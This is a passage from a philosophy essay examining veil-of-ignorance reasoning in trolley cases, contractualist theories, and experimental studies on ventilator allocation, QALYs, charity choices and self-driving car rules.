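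Harsanyi's and Rawls's veils fail by these standards because their choosers are interchangeable. Dworkin later proposed a veil that passes. His choosers know their talents and ambitions but not their own risk of misfortune, such as a disability, and the insurance they would buy indicates how much society owes to people who turn out to be unlucky. Dworkin argues separately for giving everyone an equal share of resources, and uses the veil only to work out what an equal share is.

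The usual veil in Switch has six interchangeable choosers and relies entirely on their self-interest, so it fails too. If you gave the six their personalities back, they would presumably still all want the trolley turned, but you would need some reason other than self-interest why their choice matters, perhaps that the bystander owes all six equal concern. The workman could then ask why equal concern means maximising their average chance of survival, when it might mean tossing a coin.

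### Comparing complaints one at a time

Scanlon's alternative is to consider each person's complaint against an option without adding different people's complaints together. As later contractualists developed it, you choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest. In the case of five legs against one life, this rules out turning the trolley, since nobody's complaint about losing a leg is nearly as strong as the workman's complaint about losing his life.

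The method is harder to apply when nobody knows who will suffer. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, discusses an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each of them with a paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a separate 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed, and otherwise does nothing.
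- Vaccine 3 is certain to save 999,000 children unharmed, and certain to do nothing for 1,000 others whose identities we know.

Ex post contractualists consider the complaints people will have after the outcome is known. At least one child is almost certain to die with Vaccine 2, and 1,000 will die with Vaccine 3, so they choose Vaccine 1. Ex ante contractualists, such as Frick, consider each child's prospects beforehand and discount a complaint by how unlikely the harm is. A one in a thousand risk of death is a weaker complaint than a certain paralysed leg, so they choose Vaccine 2. They think Vaccine 3 is the worst because the 1,000 children who die with it have no chance of surviving.

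Frick argues that we would choose Vaccine 2 if we were treating only one child and cared only about her. If full health is worth 10 to her and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, Vaccine 1 is worth 8 and Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99. The same goes for every other child. Whatever happens, we can truthfully tell each family that we did what was best for their child given what we knew. The bystander's similar claim, that the workman had a good chance, is false.

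Rüger replies that ex ante contractualists give ignorance too much weight. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and will kill them all unless you choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, the person inside will die. If he shoots at the other 25, the bullets won't get through, but the breaking glass will disfigure the people inside, leaving them at 9.5 on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 10. If you can see a woman called Zeta in the ordinary box, both kinds of contractualist will save her. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage's expected score is about 9.62 if he shoots at the ordinary box and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. An ex ante contractualist must then let one person die to spare the other 25 disfigurement. Rüger can't see why it should matter whether the boxes are opaque.

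Someone using an imagined veil would also treat the two versions alike, but she would let Zeta die in both, because she relies on the same averages whether or not she can see into the boxes.

Steuwer thinks a complaint gets weaker only if the harm was objectively uncertain. An untossed coin would count, but ignorance about who is already in which box would not. This view would protect the person in the ordinary box. It would also mean that workmen who draw lots for their places have weaker complaints before the draw but not afterwards, even if nobody has looked at the result. Rüger doubts that such objective chances exist, and thinks a moral theory is less attractive if it depends on them.

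The two kinds of contractualism have different implications in Switch as well.

| | Everyone knows who is where | Nobody knows who is where |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined veil | Turn the trolley | Turn the trolley |
| Ex ante contractualism | Toss a coin | Turn the trolley |
| Ex post contractualism | All options tie | All options tie |

When everyone knows who is on which track, an ex ante contractualist seems to agree with Taurek, as a follower of *ex ante* maximin did, because a coin toss leaves nobody facing certain death. When nobody knows, the bystander should turn the trolley because that gives everyone a smaller risk of dying. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, defends an ex post rule that compares the strongest complaint we can expect from each option. In Switch, this rule leaves the options tied, as plain maximin does, so the bystander may choose any of them.

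Most people think the numbers matter more than this. In his later work, Scanlon suggested that a contractualist can let extra people break the tie. If there were one person on each track, their claims would balance. If a second person were then added to the main track and the bystander still treated the claims as balanced, she could object that her life had made no difference to his decision. So the bystander has a reason to save the larger group that doesn't depend on adding up lives or imagining that he might be anyone on the tracks. But this is an argument about whom to rescue, and the workman can still object that he didn't need rescuing until the bystander turned the trolley towards him.

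## Whether the exercise makes real people more impartial

Scanlon thought the veil could correct our bias towards ourselves. Whether it does is a question about psychology. People might do the exercise and judge as they would have anyway, or they might change their minds for reasons that have nothing to do with fairness.

### Asking about the bridge twice

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports the best-known tests, seven experiments with 6,261 participants. The researchers preregistered four of them, meaning they recorded their predictions and methods before collecting the data.

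The basic design has two stages. In the Footbridge experiment, some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people, and said whether, purely out of self-interest, they would want the bystander to push. They then read the ordinary version and judged it morally. A control group read and judged only the ordinary version. The experimenters compared the two groups' moral judgements, because people predictably prefer a 5/6 chance of living to a 1/6 chance. Most people object to pushing, but those who had done the exercise were more likely to approve.

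The same thing happened in three other cases. *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (Suttie, 2019) describes a hospital case in which taking one patient off oxygen would save nine earthquake victims. People who had imagined being any of the ten were more willing to take the oxygen away and judged the choice more favorably on moral grounds.

In the charity case, American participants chose between a charity that would use $200 to cure two people of blindness in India and one that would use it to cure one person in the United States. The experimenters picked one participant at random and sent $200 to the charity that person had chosen. The veiled participants, who had first imagined a one in three chance of being the American and a two in three chance of being one of the Indians, chose the Indian charity more often than the others, according to Marketplace's *Want to be fair try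 ignorance* (2020).

In the last case, a self-driving car is heading for nine pedestrians and can save them only by swerving into a wall, which would kill its passenger. Participants who had imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger were more likely to approve of programming the car to swerve.

The exercise makes people work with numbers, think about chances and imagine being somebody else, and any of these might change their answers. Huang and colleagues tested this in a further study of the car with 735 people. The control group did a version of the exercise with the odds reversed, imagining a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 1 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian. Both groups therefore did similar sums and imagined both roles, but the group with an equal chance of being each person approved of swerving more often. The researchers also report ruling out anchoring, the tendency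 to stay close to an answer you have just given.

Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, give the equal odds less weight, arguing that people choose to save the greater number once a scenario lets them see it from everyone's side. The results with reversed odds count against this as a complete explanation, because both groups saw both sides. But if you are 90% likely to be the passenger, you have a selfish reason to let the pedestrians die, and having just thought that way may make you less willing to approve of swerving. The comparison therefore can't separate how far the equal odds raised approval from how far the reversed odds lowered it.

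### The last ventilator

*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) used the same two stages for a choice between two patients, during a peak of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. In the scenario, a doctor has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived first, and staff are already preparing to connect him when a 25-year-old comes in. Whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. Participants said whether it would be morally acceptable to give the younger patient the ventilator.

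The veiled group had first imagined an even chance of being either patient. If the older one gets the ventilator, you have a 50% chance of living another 15 years, or 7.5 years on average. If the younger one gets it, you have a 50% chance of living another 55 years, or 27.5 years on average.

In the first study, with 414 participants, 53% of the control group and 66% of the veiled group approved of giving the ventilator to the younger patient. In the second, with 1,256, the figures were 53% and 61%. The larger study had enough older participants to compare age groups.

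| Age of participant | Approved, control group | Wanted it for themselves behind the veil | Approved after the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 83% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 75% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% | 62% |

Without the exercise, the youngest participants were twice as likely as the oldest to approve of favouring the young. With it, the three age groups gave nearly the same answer. Most older people in the control group opposed the idea, but most who did the exercise accepted it. Among the youngest, the exercise made little difference and, if anything, slightly reduced approval. If the experimenters had recruited only people under 31, they would have found no effect, even though the exercise would have been working just as well.

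Only 37 people aged 60 or over remained in the veiled group, so their true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 76%. The experimenters had dropped everyone who failed a comprehension check, which removed 45% of the veiled participants but only 13% of the control group, partly because the veiled participants had to pass two checks rather than one. When those people are included, approval among the oldest rises from 33% in the control group to 55% in the veiled group, while approval among the youngest stays at about 64%. The remaining gap of eight points could be chance. The gap certainly seems to have shrunk, but the evidence that it disappeared is weaker.

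Age still affected participants' answers behind the veil, even though all of them were told to imagine even odds of being either patient. A self-interested participant would give the ventilator to the younger patient, because that choice offered an average of 20 more years of life. Yet 38% of the oldest participants didn't want him to get it, compared with 17% of the youngest. Perhaps a 70-year-old who tries to imagine being either 25 or 65 pictures being 65 more vividly. Or perhaps she thinks that nobody should lose a place in the queue, and couldn't put this aside when asked to be selfish.

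Many participants also distinguished between what they would want and what is right. Of the 492 people in the veiled group, 381 wanted the younger patient to have the ventilator when they didn't know which patient they would be, but only 301 then called this morally acceptable. At least 80 people therefore wanted the choice behind the veil but didn't consider it morally acceptable, and the workman on the side track could cite their answers in support of his objection.

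### Why more pushing may not mean more fairness

Paulo and Pölzler propose two tests for the veil. The first is effectiveness, or whether the exercise makes people more impartial. A simple way to check is to compare how closely people's judgements follow their own circumstances before and after the exercise. If the rich prefer one rule and the poor another, and the difference shrinks after the exercise, the veil is probably working, as long as nothing else explains the change.

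The ventilator studies come close to this test. They measure a gap in views between people who would tend to gain from a rule and people who would tend to lose, and the gap closes after the exercise. Self-interest is the obvious explanation for the original gap, though not a certain one, since older people may simply have grown up with stricter ideas about waiting their turn. The exercise moved the group that had most to lose.

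Paulo and Pölzler also think a shift of 0.1 on a seven-point scale would clearly be too small an effect, but they leave open whether 0.3 or 0.5 would be enough. In the second ventilator study, the average rating rose by only 0.38, but the gap between the youngest and oldest participants, which is the better measure of impartiality, fell from 1.46 to 0.17.

Footbridge has no such gap, because the person answering is a bystander in no danger, with no friends on the track or the bridge. Greene told Suttie that people's choices in the 2019 experiments didn't differ with their race, gender or other characteristics, and took this as a sign that the method could help many people. The same finding also means that there was no bias of this kind for the veil to remove.

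The experimenters could reply that a bystander with no stake can still be partial. He may see the man at the railing clearly but think of the five as a number, and imagining that he might be any of the six could make him take the five more seriously. This may happen to some people. But others refuse to push because they think it wrong to kill a man for the sake of others, and the exercise has them do a calculation that leaves this out. If they approve of pushing afterwards, they may only have become less opposed to such killing, and no fairer to anyone. The experiment doesn't show whether people who change their minds have become fairer or just less opposed to such killing.

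Being willing to push doesn't seem to be a sign of impartiality in general. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* compares people's answers to cases like Footbridge with their views on helping strangers and making sacrifices themselves. People who were readier to sacrifice one person to save several were no more impartial in those views. This is evidence about people's settled attitudes, so the veil might still make someone more impartial, but counting how many people are willing to push wouldn't show that it had.

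An experimenter could test for partiality by adding the bystander's brother to Switch. Suppose that, without the exercise, 30% of people would turn the trolley if the brother were on the side track and 90% would if he were one of the five. If both figures moved to 70% after the exercise, it would have removed the favouritism. If they instead rose to 40% and 100%, it would have made people more willing to turn the trolley without reducing the favouritism.

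The charity experiment falls between the ventilator and Footbridge cases. Its participants were Americans choosing between curing one American and curing two Indians, so they may well have favoured their own country. But because the Indian charity cured more people, participants could have switched to it when the exercise drew their attention to the numbers, without becoming more impartial. A cleaner test would have each charity cure one person. Americans who favoured Americans would then mostly choose the American charity, and if the exercise makes people more impartial, it should bring their choices closer to an even split.

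People also have some stake in the rules for self-driving cars, because they can imagine buying one. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes an earlier study by Frank and colleagues, in which people prompted to take the passenger's view were more willing to sacrifice a pedestrian than people prompted to take the pedestrian's. But even among those who took the passenger's view, a majority preferred to sacrifice the passenger. The article concludes that self-protection biases these judgements less than you might expect, so the veil has only a small bias to correct.

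### How the question is put

Paulo and Pölzler's second test is robustness. People's answers behind the veil shouldn't depend on morally irrelevant details, such as whether you tell them to forget their age or their sex first. When Paulo and Pölzler wrote in 2020, nobody had tested the veil for this.

Bruno et al. (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, have since tested two kinds of veil, one modelled on Rawls and one on Harsanyi's equal chances, using dilemmas about self-driving cars. The exercise affected people's reasoning, but the effect seemed to depend on the order in which they received the information. This counts against the veil's robustness, though perhaps not heavily, because it is harder to ignore your place once you know it, as a bystander must if he knows his brother is on the side track, than to reason before you have learned it.

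Small changes in wording might also matter. Huang and colleagues asked whether giving the ventilator to the younger patient was "morally acceptable". They point out that this question makes people judge one option by itself and may bring prohibitions to mind, whereas asking which option is morally better might have encouraged people to compare outcomes.

The choice of odds may have a larger effect. Paulo and Pölzler note that a 5/6 chance of being saved is very tempting, and that people who weren't told the odds might fear much worse ones. Because such emergencies are rare, they suggest that a version closer to Rawls's would place you in a society of 1,000, with a 5 in 1,000 chance of being saved and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed.

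The chance of being saved is still five times the chance of being killed. But suppose you would dislike living where bystanders may push people off bridges, and count this as a loss of *c*, where death is a loss of 1. In the six-person version, pushing improves your chance of living by 4/6, so you would reject it only if *c* were more than 0.67. In the society of 1,000, it improves your chance by only 4/1,000, so you would reject it if *c* were more than 0.004. A person could therefore want the man pushed in the experiment and vote against pushing as a general rule without being inconsistent.

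Which positions people imagine occupying can also determine their answer. PsyPost's *New study reveals how intellectual humility influences existentially relevant moral decisions* reports a study in which people judged a hypothetical vaccine trial. Some first imagined taking part, with equal chances of getting the vaccine or a placebo. They tended to support the trial less than the control group did, except for the most intellectually arrogant, whose support didn't fall. If the greater good lies in having a tested vaccine, this veil tended to reduce support for it. But the exercise included only the trial's two groups, not the public, who would benefit from its results. This is like asking people about Switch after telling them they are certainly on the side track.

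### People with a share and people without

Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010) had participants choose how to divide goods. Some were veiled stakeholders, who would receive one of the shares but did not know which. Others were observers, who would receive nothing and so, like the bystander in Switch, had nothing at stake. The observers chose significantly more equal distributions, and the difference seemed to come from the stakeholders' attitudes to risk.

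A small example makes this plausible. You can divide money between two people by giving them 14 each, or by giving one 30 and the other nothing. If you will get one of the shares at random and don't mind risk, you prefer the second division, because your expected share is 15 rather than 14. An observer with no share at stake sees one person with 30 and one with nothing, and may well think the equal division better.

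Paulo and Pölzler take the published version of this experiment, from 2013, as evidence that the veil is less effective at producing impartiality than a spectator's point of view, but that seems to go too far. Neither chooser in the example favours one of the two people over the other, and an impartial person can prefer either division. The experiment does support Rawls's complaint that Harsanyi's method lets people's attitudes to gambling influence their choices. In the case of five legs against one life, a bystander who likes risk might imagine himself among the six and turn the trolley for the 5/6 chance of a full life, and the man on the side track would then die partly because the bystander likes gambling.

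### The highest average or the best minimum

In the 2019 dilemmas and the ventilator studies, the exercise moved people towards the option with the higher average. Experiments on dividing income and work have had different results.

In the 1980s Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked groups of students to discuss four principles for distributing income and agree on one. Most groups chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. No group chose Rawls's difference principle, which allows only inequalities that benefit the worst off. Other researchers later replicated the result.

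The table shows how this compromise differs from the two simpler rules. It uses five equally likely incomes, in thousands of dollars.

| Scheme | Incomes | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 15, 16, 17, 18 | 14 | 16 |
| B | 12, 17, 22, 27, 32 | 12 | 22 |
| C | 5, 20, 25, 35, 40 | 5 | 25 |

Under maximin the choice is A, and under a rule that maximizes the average it is C. Among the distributions with a minimum of at least 10, B has the highest average. A group that chooses B accepts a slightly lower minimum than A's in return for a much higher average. Neither Rawls's parties nor Harsanyi's observer would choose B if they valued each unit of income equally.

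Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, found that people who chose a principle for an AI assistant without knowing their own position in the group were more likely to want it to help the worst-off. According to PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, they ran five studies with 2,508 people, who did a harvesting task on a computer with the assistant's help. Some players had richer fields than others, and the assistant could either raise the group's total harvest or help the players who were doing worst.

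Weidinger and colleagues also asked people about their choice after they learned their places. Those who had chosen behind the veil were more likely than others to keep endorsing their principle. This is relevant to Barry's "So what?" because it suggests that people sometimes stand by a choice they made in ignorance. In the harvesting task, however, players who did so could lose at most part of a harvest. Few people would expect the man on the bridge, who would lose his life, to stand by his earlier choice as readily.

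These findings conflict less than they seem to. The table shows what the two simple rules favour in each experiment, using leximin to break ties under maximin.

| Experiment | Highest average | Best worst position | Effect or result behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | Push | Tie, broken in favour of pushing | More approval of pushing |
| Charity | India | Tie, broken in favour of India | More donations to India |
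| Ventilator | Younger patient | Younger patient | More approval of choosing the younger |
| Harvesting | Raise the total | Help the worst-off | More support for the worst-off |
| Income groups | Highest average income | Highest minimum income | High average with a guaranteed minimum |

In the ventilator case, the worst outcome is dying at 25 if the older patient gets the machine and dying at 65 if the younger one does, so even an extremely cautious person would favour the younger patient. Leximin and expected utility agree in the first three cases, so when people choose the larger number there, we can't tell whether they care about the average or about those who do worst. The two rules disagree in the last two cases, and there people behind the veil give some protection to those who do worst.

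Huang and colleagues describe the choices in their dilemmas as more utilitarian, and Greene and colleagues later argued that the experiments support consequentialism. But the choices fit leximin, which gives priority to the worst-off, as well as they fit utilitarianism. The case of five legs against one life would distinguish the two theories, since expected utility can favour turning the trolley there and leximin can't. We would learn more about how people weigh risks from an experiment on that case than from another one on five deaths against one.

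Other differences between the designs could also affect the results. The harvesting players had only two principles to choose from. Someone who wanted a scheme like B but was offered only A and C might well take A, and would look like a follower of Rawls. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students discussed their choice and had to agree, which may favour compromises, while the participants in the 2019 experiments answered alone. Paulo and Pölzler also point out that the income studies usually hid only people's income, not their sex or race, and often tested a whole imitation of the original position at once. Without a similar comparison group that knew its place, such a study can't show how the veil changed people's choices.

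A player who knows that her field is rich has a selfish reason to favour the total harvest, and a player who knows that hers is poor has a selfish reason to favour the worst-off. The veil removes both reasons. Whether the average answer moves towards the total or towards the worst-off therefore also depends partly on how many people of each kind are in the control group, just as the overall shift in the ventilator study depended on how many participants were old.

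### Less selfish and further apart

More recent work tests behaviour as well as opinions. In *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us* (2024, revised November 2025), Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe reminded some participants that they might have ended up in the other role. This made people behave less selfishly whether or not the experimenters described the situation as a market, which is a good sign for the veil's robustness. The market description made people more selfish overall, apparently because they cared less about the other person, while their moral concerns stayed about as strong.

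Pölzler is now leading a larger project on the veil, *Making Morality Impartial*, at the University of Graz from October 2025 to September 2028. According to its summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, some of today's moral polarisation is due to partiality, and the project is meant to study the veil as a way of reducing that partiality.

One laboratory experiment suggests that making people less partial won't necessarily make them agree. In *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, Kurschilgen (2021) asked some participants to state their moral opinions behind a veil before they made choices that affected themselves and others, and told some of them what their peers had done. According to UniDistance's summary, *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile*, people who had stated their opinions were less selfish but disagreed more, because those who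 valued equality and those who valued efficiency each followed their own ideal more closely. Knowing what their peers had done didn't reduce the disagreement. For example, two people dividing money might both stop trying to get the larger share, but one would then insist on 14 each while the other insisted on 30 for one person and nothing for the other, because the total is larger.

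## Rules made before anyone knows who will be affected

When you put Switch behind the veil, you ignore who is on which track, which everyone at the scene can see. A town council writing a rule for bystanders has much less to ignore. Its members really don't know whether a runaway trolley will ever threaten them, or where they will be standing if it does. If they decide that bystanders should turn trolleys towards the smaller group, a bystander who follows the rule years later can tell most workmen, as the islanders' captain could, that the rule had improved their chances too. But the council's members still know their own ages, jobs and health, and a Beam Fitter among them knows that he works alone.

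### Judging a rule instead of an act

When people choose a rule from behind the veil, the relevant odds are their chances over a lifetime of being saved or killed under it. Paulo and Pölzler suggest a society of 1,000 in which the rule saves five people and kills one. The other 994 are never in a trolley case, but the rule may still affect how they live.

A rule also has to work when fallible people apply it. In Footbridge we assume that the man's body will stop the trolley, but a real bystander would have to guess. A push kills one person whether or not it works and saves five if it does, so a rule of pushing saves more lives than it takes only if more than one push in five works. Throwing a switch is presumably far more reliable. Someone behind the veil could therefore accept a rule for switches and reject one for footbridges without thinking that pushing is worse in itself.

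Transplant differs from Switch mainly in what people would do once they knew the rule. Suppose one person in a hundred stops seeing doctors for fear of becoming a donor, and half of those people die of something a doctor would have caught. That is five extra deaths per 1,000 people. A rule that lets bystanders throw switches would change hardly anyone's habits.

| Per 1,000 people, over a lifetime | Switch rule | Transplant rule |
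|---|---|---|
| Saved in emergencies | 5 | 5 |
| Killed to save them | 1 | 1 |
| Die because they avoid doctors | 0 | 5 |
| Net lives saved | 4 | −1 |

So the veil can support the common verdict on both cases if you apply it to rules instead of a single operation, but it seems to do so for the wrong reason. The young man's complaint is that the surgeon would kill him, which has nothing to do with other people skipping their check-ups. If people were braver, and only one in 500 avoided doctors, the rule would cause one extra death instead of five. It would then save three lives overall, and people behind the veil would favour killing him.

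The surgeon might also be sure that nobody will find out. A defender of rules can reply that people behind the veil choose public rules, and that a public rule allowing secret killings would frighten patients as much as one allowing open killings. This explains why a hospital shouldn't adopt such a rule, but it gives the surgeon little reason to obey the ban when he knows that breaking it will frighten nobody. The defender can add that a ban is useless if surgeons reconsider it every time. That is a good reason to train surgeons to follow the ban and to punish those who break it, but it still doesn't take into account what the killing would do to the young man.

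### The bomber crews

In the survival lottery, healthy people who might never have been in danger have to die for the sick. Kowalczyk mentions a wartime proposal for bomber crews, which the philosopher Jonathan Glover recounted in 1977. The proposal avoids this problem because everyone taking part was already likely to die.

As the story is often told, a flier at a base in the Pacific had a one in four chance of surviving his quota of missions. Planes could carry twice as many bombs if they left behind the fuel for the return trip, so half as many flights would be enough. The crews could therefore draw lots to decide which half would fly one way and die, and the rest wouldn't have to fly. Everyone's chance of surviving would rise from 25% to 50%. Nobody carried out the plan, and the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, who told the story, believed it but couldn't verify it.

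The lottery's arithmetic doesn't work if each crew must fly many missions. If a crew has to fly 30 missions and has a 25% chance of surviving them all, it has about a 4.5% chance of dying on each one, and 100 such crews will make about 1,660 flights in total. Fifty planes flying one way with double loads would replace only 100 of those flights. The lottery improves everyone's odds as described only if each crew has to make a single flight, with a 25% chance of returning.

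Even for a raid like that, a flier could have a reason to refuse the lottery. In *Taming Chance*, Elster (1987) says that he would prefer a shorter life expectancy with an uncertain date of death to a longer one with a known date, because the certainty would be intolerable. Suppose death is a loss of 1, and knowing beforehand that you will die adds a loss of *d*. The ordinary raid has an expected loss of 0.75 and the lottery has one of (1 + *d*)/2, so the lottery is worse if *d* is more than 0.5. One night of knowing would then have to be more than half as bad as death. That seems too much, although a flier facing certain death might disagree.

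Another reason to hesitate is that an increase in a person's chance of surviving may matter less, morally, the higher that chance already is. Stefánsson defends this view in *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*. He uses it to justify drawing lots between two people with equal claims, and saving an identified person rather than a somewhat greater number of "statistical" people, who each face a small risk.

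Suppose the value of a chance of survival is its square root. On the ordinary raid, 100 fliers each have a 25% chance, worth 0.5, for a total of 50. After the draw, 50 fliers have chances worth 1 and the other 50 have chances worth nothing, so the total is also 50 and the lottery is no better than the ordinary raid. Before the draw, however, everyone has a 50% chance, worth about 0.71, and the lottery is clearly better. The choice therefore depends on whether you judge it before or after the draw, and an officer who has to order the unlucky half into their planes is judging it after.

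The fliers would also have to trust the draw. According to Elster, no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws of the American draft lottery of 1940, and poor mixing spoiled the 1970 lottery in a similar way. He thinks people may still regard a draw as fair if every outcome was equally likely as far as anyone knew. But a flier who has just lost might not be satisfied.

If the crews had understood their odds and still refused, the veil would have given their commander little reason to overrule them. They already didn't know who would die, so he couldn't say that not knowing would have led them to agree.

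### A ventilator rule from start to finish

A hospital board has to decide in advance who gets the last ventilator when a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old both need it. As in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, either patient will live to 80 with the ventilator and die without it. The board could favour the younger patient, the older patient, or whoever arrives first.

If the board lists only the two patients' positions, as the experiments did, favouring the younger gives an average of 20 more years of life. But a rule may last for decades, and everyone who reaches 65 was once 25, so it makes more sense to list whole lives. Suppose everyone has a 1% chance of needing the last ventilator at 25, when a 65-year-old also needs it, and a 1% chance of needing it at 65, when a 25-year-old also needs it. The table shows how many years of life a person can expect to lose under each rule.

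| Rule | Someone with a whole life ahead | Someone aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patient first | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| First come, first served | 0.35 | 0.075 |
| Older patient first | 0.55 | 0 |

Next, the board members set aside their own ages and choose as if they had a whole life ahead. Favouring the younger patient then gives both the lowest expected loss and the least bad worst case, so the choice of decision rule makes no difference.

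The figures for first come, first served assume that each patient is equally likely to arrive first. Under that assumption, the order of arrival is what Elster calls a natural lottery, where the decision depends on an event that nobody arranged for the purpose. Such a lottery is fair only if nobody can influence or predict the event. Darius and his rivals agreed that the empire would go to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place, but Darius had arranged for his horse to meet a mare there. Patients can have an advantage without cheating, since those who own a car and live near the hospital tend to arrive sooner.

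If the board wants to leave the older patient some chance, it could use a weighted lottery. West German medical schools once admitted applicants this way, with chances in proportion to their points. If the board weights the draw by the years each patient stands to gain, 55 and 15, the younger patient gets the ventilator 79% of the time. Someone with a whole life ahead can then expect to lose 0.24 years, more than if the board favours the younger patient but less than under first come, first served.

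But the board members may remember how old they are. As the last column shows, a 60-year-old can no longer be the 25-year-old patient, so the rule that is best over a whole life is the worst for her. She could prefer another rule without being consciously selfish. Huang and colleagues say that self-interest is most likely to influence policy when there is no clear measure of fairness or when the costs and benefits fall unequally. In a study they cite, Chinese and American participants agreed that the United States should bear more of the cost of limiting climate change than China. The Chinese participants put the American share at much more than half, while the Americans put it at only somewhat more than half.

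Age can also affect which principle seems natural. If older people are much more likely to die of a disease, a rule of saving the most years of life may give them the vaccine first. Suppose a dose prevents a 2% risk of death at 65 and a 0.01% risk at 25. It then saves an average of 0.3 years of life for the older person and 0.0055 for the younger. A board of 60-year-olds might support counting years of life for vaccines and first come, first served for ventilators, with a respectable argument for each. A useful check would be to ask them to defend one principle for both.

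In the cases so far, the younger patient has had fewer years and also stands to gain more. These considerations conflict if the ventilator would give the patient of 25 only 10 more years and the patient of 65 another 15. Counting only the years ahead favours saving the older patient. On a whole-life view, the two die at 35 and 65 if the younger is saved, and at 25 and 80 if the older is. Maximising the average still favours saving the older patient, since it gives an average of 52.5 years rather than 50. Maximin favours saving the younger, because the shorter of the two lives is then 35 years rather than 25.

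Even a mild preference for the worse off can change the answer. If a life is worth the square root of its length, saving the younger patient gives an average of 6.99 and saving the older gives 6.97. If you apply the square root only to the years ahead, saving the older patient gives a clearly higher average. So the whole-life view makes a difference only if you also give some priority to people who have had less.

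Finally, a doctor has to justify the rule to a man of 65 who will die without the ventilator. Her best argument would be that the same rule protected him when he was 25. But that is true only if the rule existed 40 years ago, and a rule written during the pandemic did not. The board could apply the rule only to people who are now under 25, so that everyone who is denied a ventilator under it has first had its protection, but then it wouldn't affect any 65-year-old for 40 years. The doctor can still say that the man has already had the 40 years that the younger patient would lose. I think this is a good reason, but she could give it without mentioning a veil.

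It might not satisfy everyone. Huang and colleagues report that in 2020 Roger Severino, who directed the civil rights office of the US health department, condemned such policies as "ruthless utilitarianism" and said he would investigate those who applied them. Reasoning from the averages would also support taking the ventilator from an older patient who was already using it, which seems much closer to killing him.

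### Ranking patients by quality of life

Hospitals can count health as well as years. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life weighted by the person's health. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with a serious disability might count as 0.6. If two patients would each live ten more years, one in full health and the other with the disability, treating the first produces 10 QALYs and treating the second 6.

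John Harris, who had proposed the survival lottery, objected to this in 1987. He called it double jeopardy when a person who has already had the bad luck to become disabled then loses the treatment because of the disability. He thought that people who want to go on living have an equal claim to do so, whatever their health.

Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson answered with a veil of ignorance in 1995. In the passage quoted by Paulo and Pölzler, they imagine two self-interested people who need the same life-saving treatment. Each knows the details of both patients' conditions but not which patient they are. To serve their own interests, they would save the patient with the greater interest in continuing to live. So they would use QALYs, provided QALYs measure that interest accurately.

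With an even chance of being either patient, you can expect 5 QALYs if the healthy patient gets the treatment, 3 if the disabled one does, and 4 if the doctors toss a coin. The toss therefore gives you the equivalent of one year of full health less than treating the healthy patient. But much depends on where the figure of 0.6 comes from. It may mean that people would give up four years out of ten to be cured, and someone could make that trade and still want to live as much as anybody else. If disabled people themselves rate their lives at 0.95, the difference is only about six weeks, and even a modest concern for fairness could justify the toss.

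The whole-life view helps Harris's case. Suppose both patients are 30, and the second has been disabled from birth. At 0.6 QALYs a year, the disabled patient has had 18 QALYs so far, while the healthy patient has had 30. If the doctors treat the healthy patient, the lifetime totals are 40 for the healthy patient and 18 for the disabled one. If they treat the disabled patient, the totals are 30 and 24. Expected utility favours treating the healthy patient, because the average is 29 instead of 27, but maximin favours treating the disabled patient, because the lowest total rises from 18 to 24. The double jeopardy objection is about adding a loss to a life that has already gone worse, so people behind the veil can't take it into account if they consider only future years.

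Disability also differs from age under a standing rule. A rule that favours the young can make up for the burden it puts on old people, because it favoured them when they were young, but a rule that favours patients without disabilities never favours someone disabled from birth.

Paulo and Pölzler suggest that if most people chose QALYs in an experiment of this kind, it would undermine Harris's argument. The result would count against any claim by Harris that people behind the veil would reject QALYs. But a majority might prefer QALYs because few people expect to be disabled, so the result would do less to answer the complaint about double jeopardy.

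### Programming a car in advance

A self-driving car also follows rules that people wrote before they knew who would be in front of it. In the experiment with nine pedestrians and one passenger, you have a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, but real people know whether they ride in these cars. Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 do. In one emergency, each rider has a 1% chance of being the passenger and about a 0.9% chance of being one of the pedestrians. Swerving to save the pedestrians therefore slightly raises the riders' risk of dying and lowers everyone else's. If more than one person in nine rides in the cars, it lowers the riders' risk too.

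People can also refuse to ride in a car that might sacrifice them. Suppose the town's roads would kill 100 people over some period if everyone drove themselves, and 50 if everyone used self-driving cars. If swerving saves one more person but leads 5% of drivers to keep driving themselves, their choice adds 2.5 deaths. A chooser behind the veil might then prefer cars that protect their passengers, even though she would want the car to swerve in each emergency.

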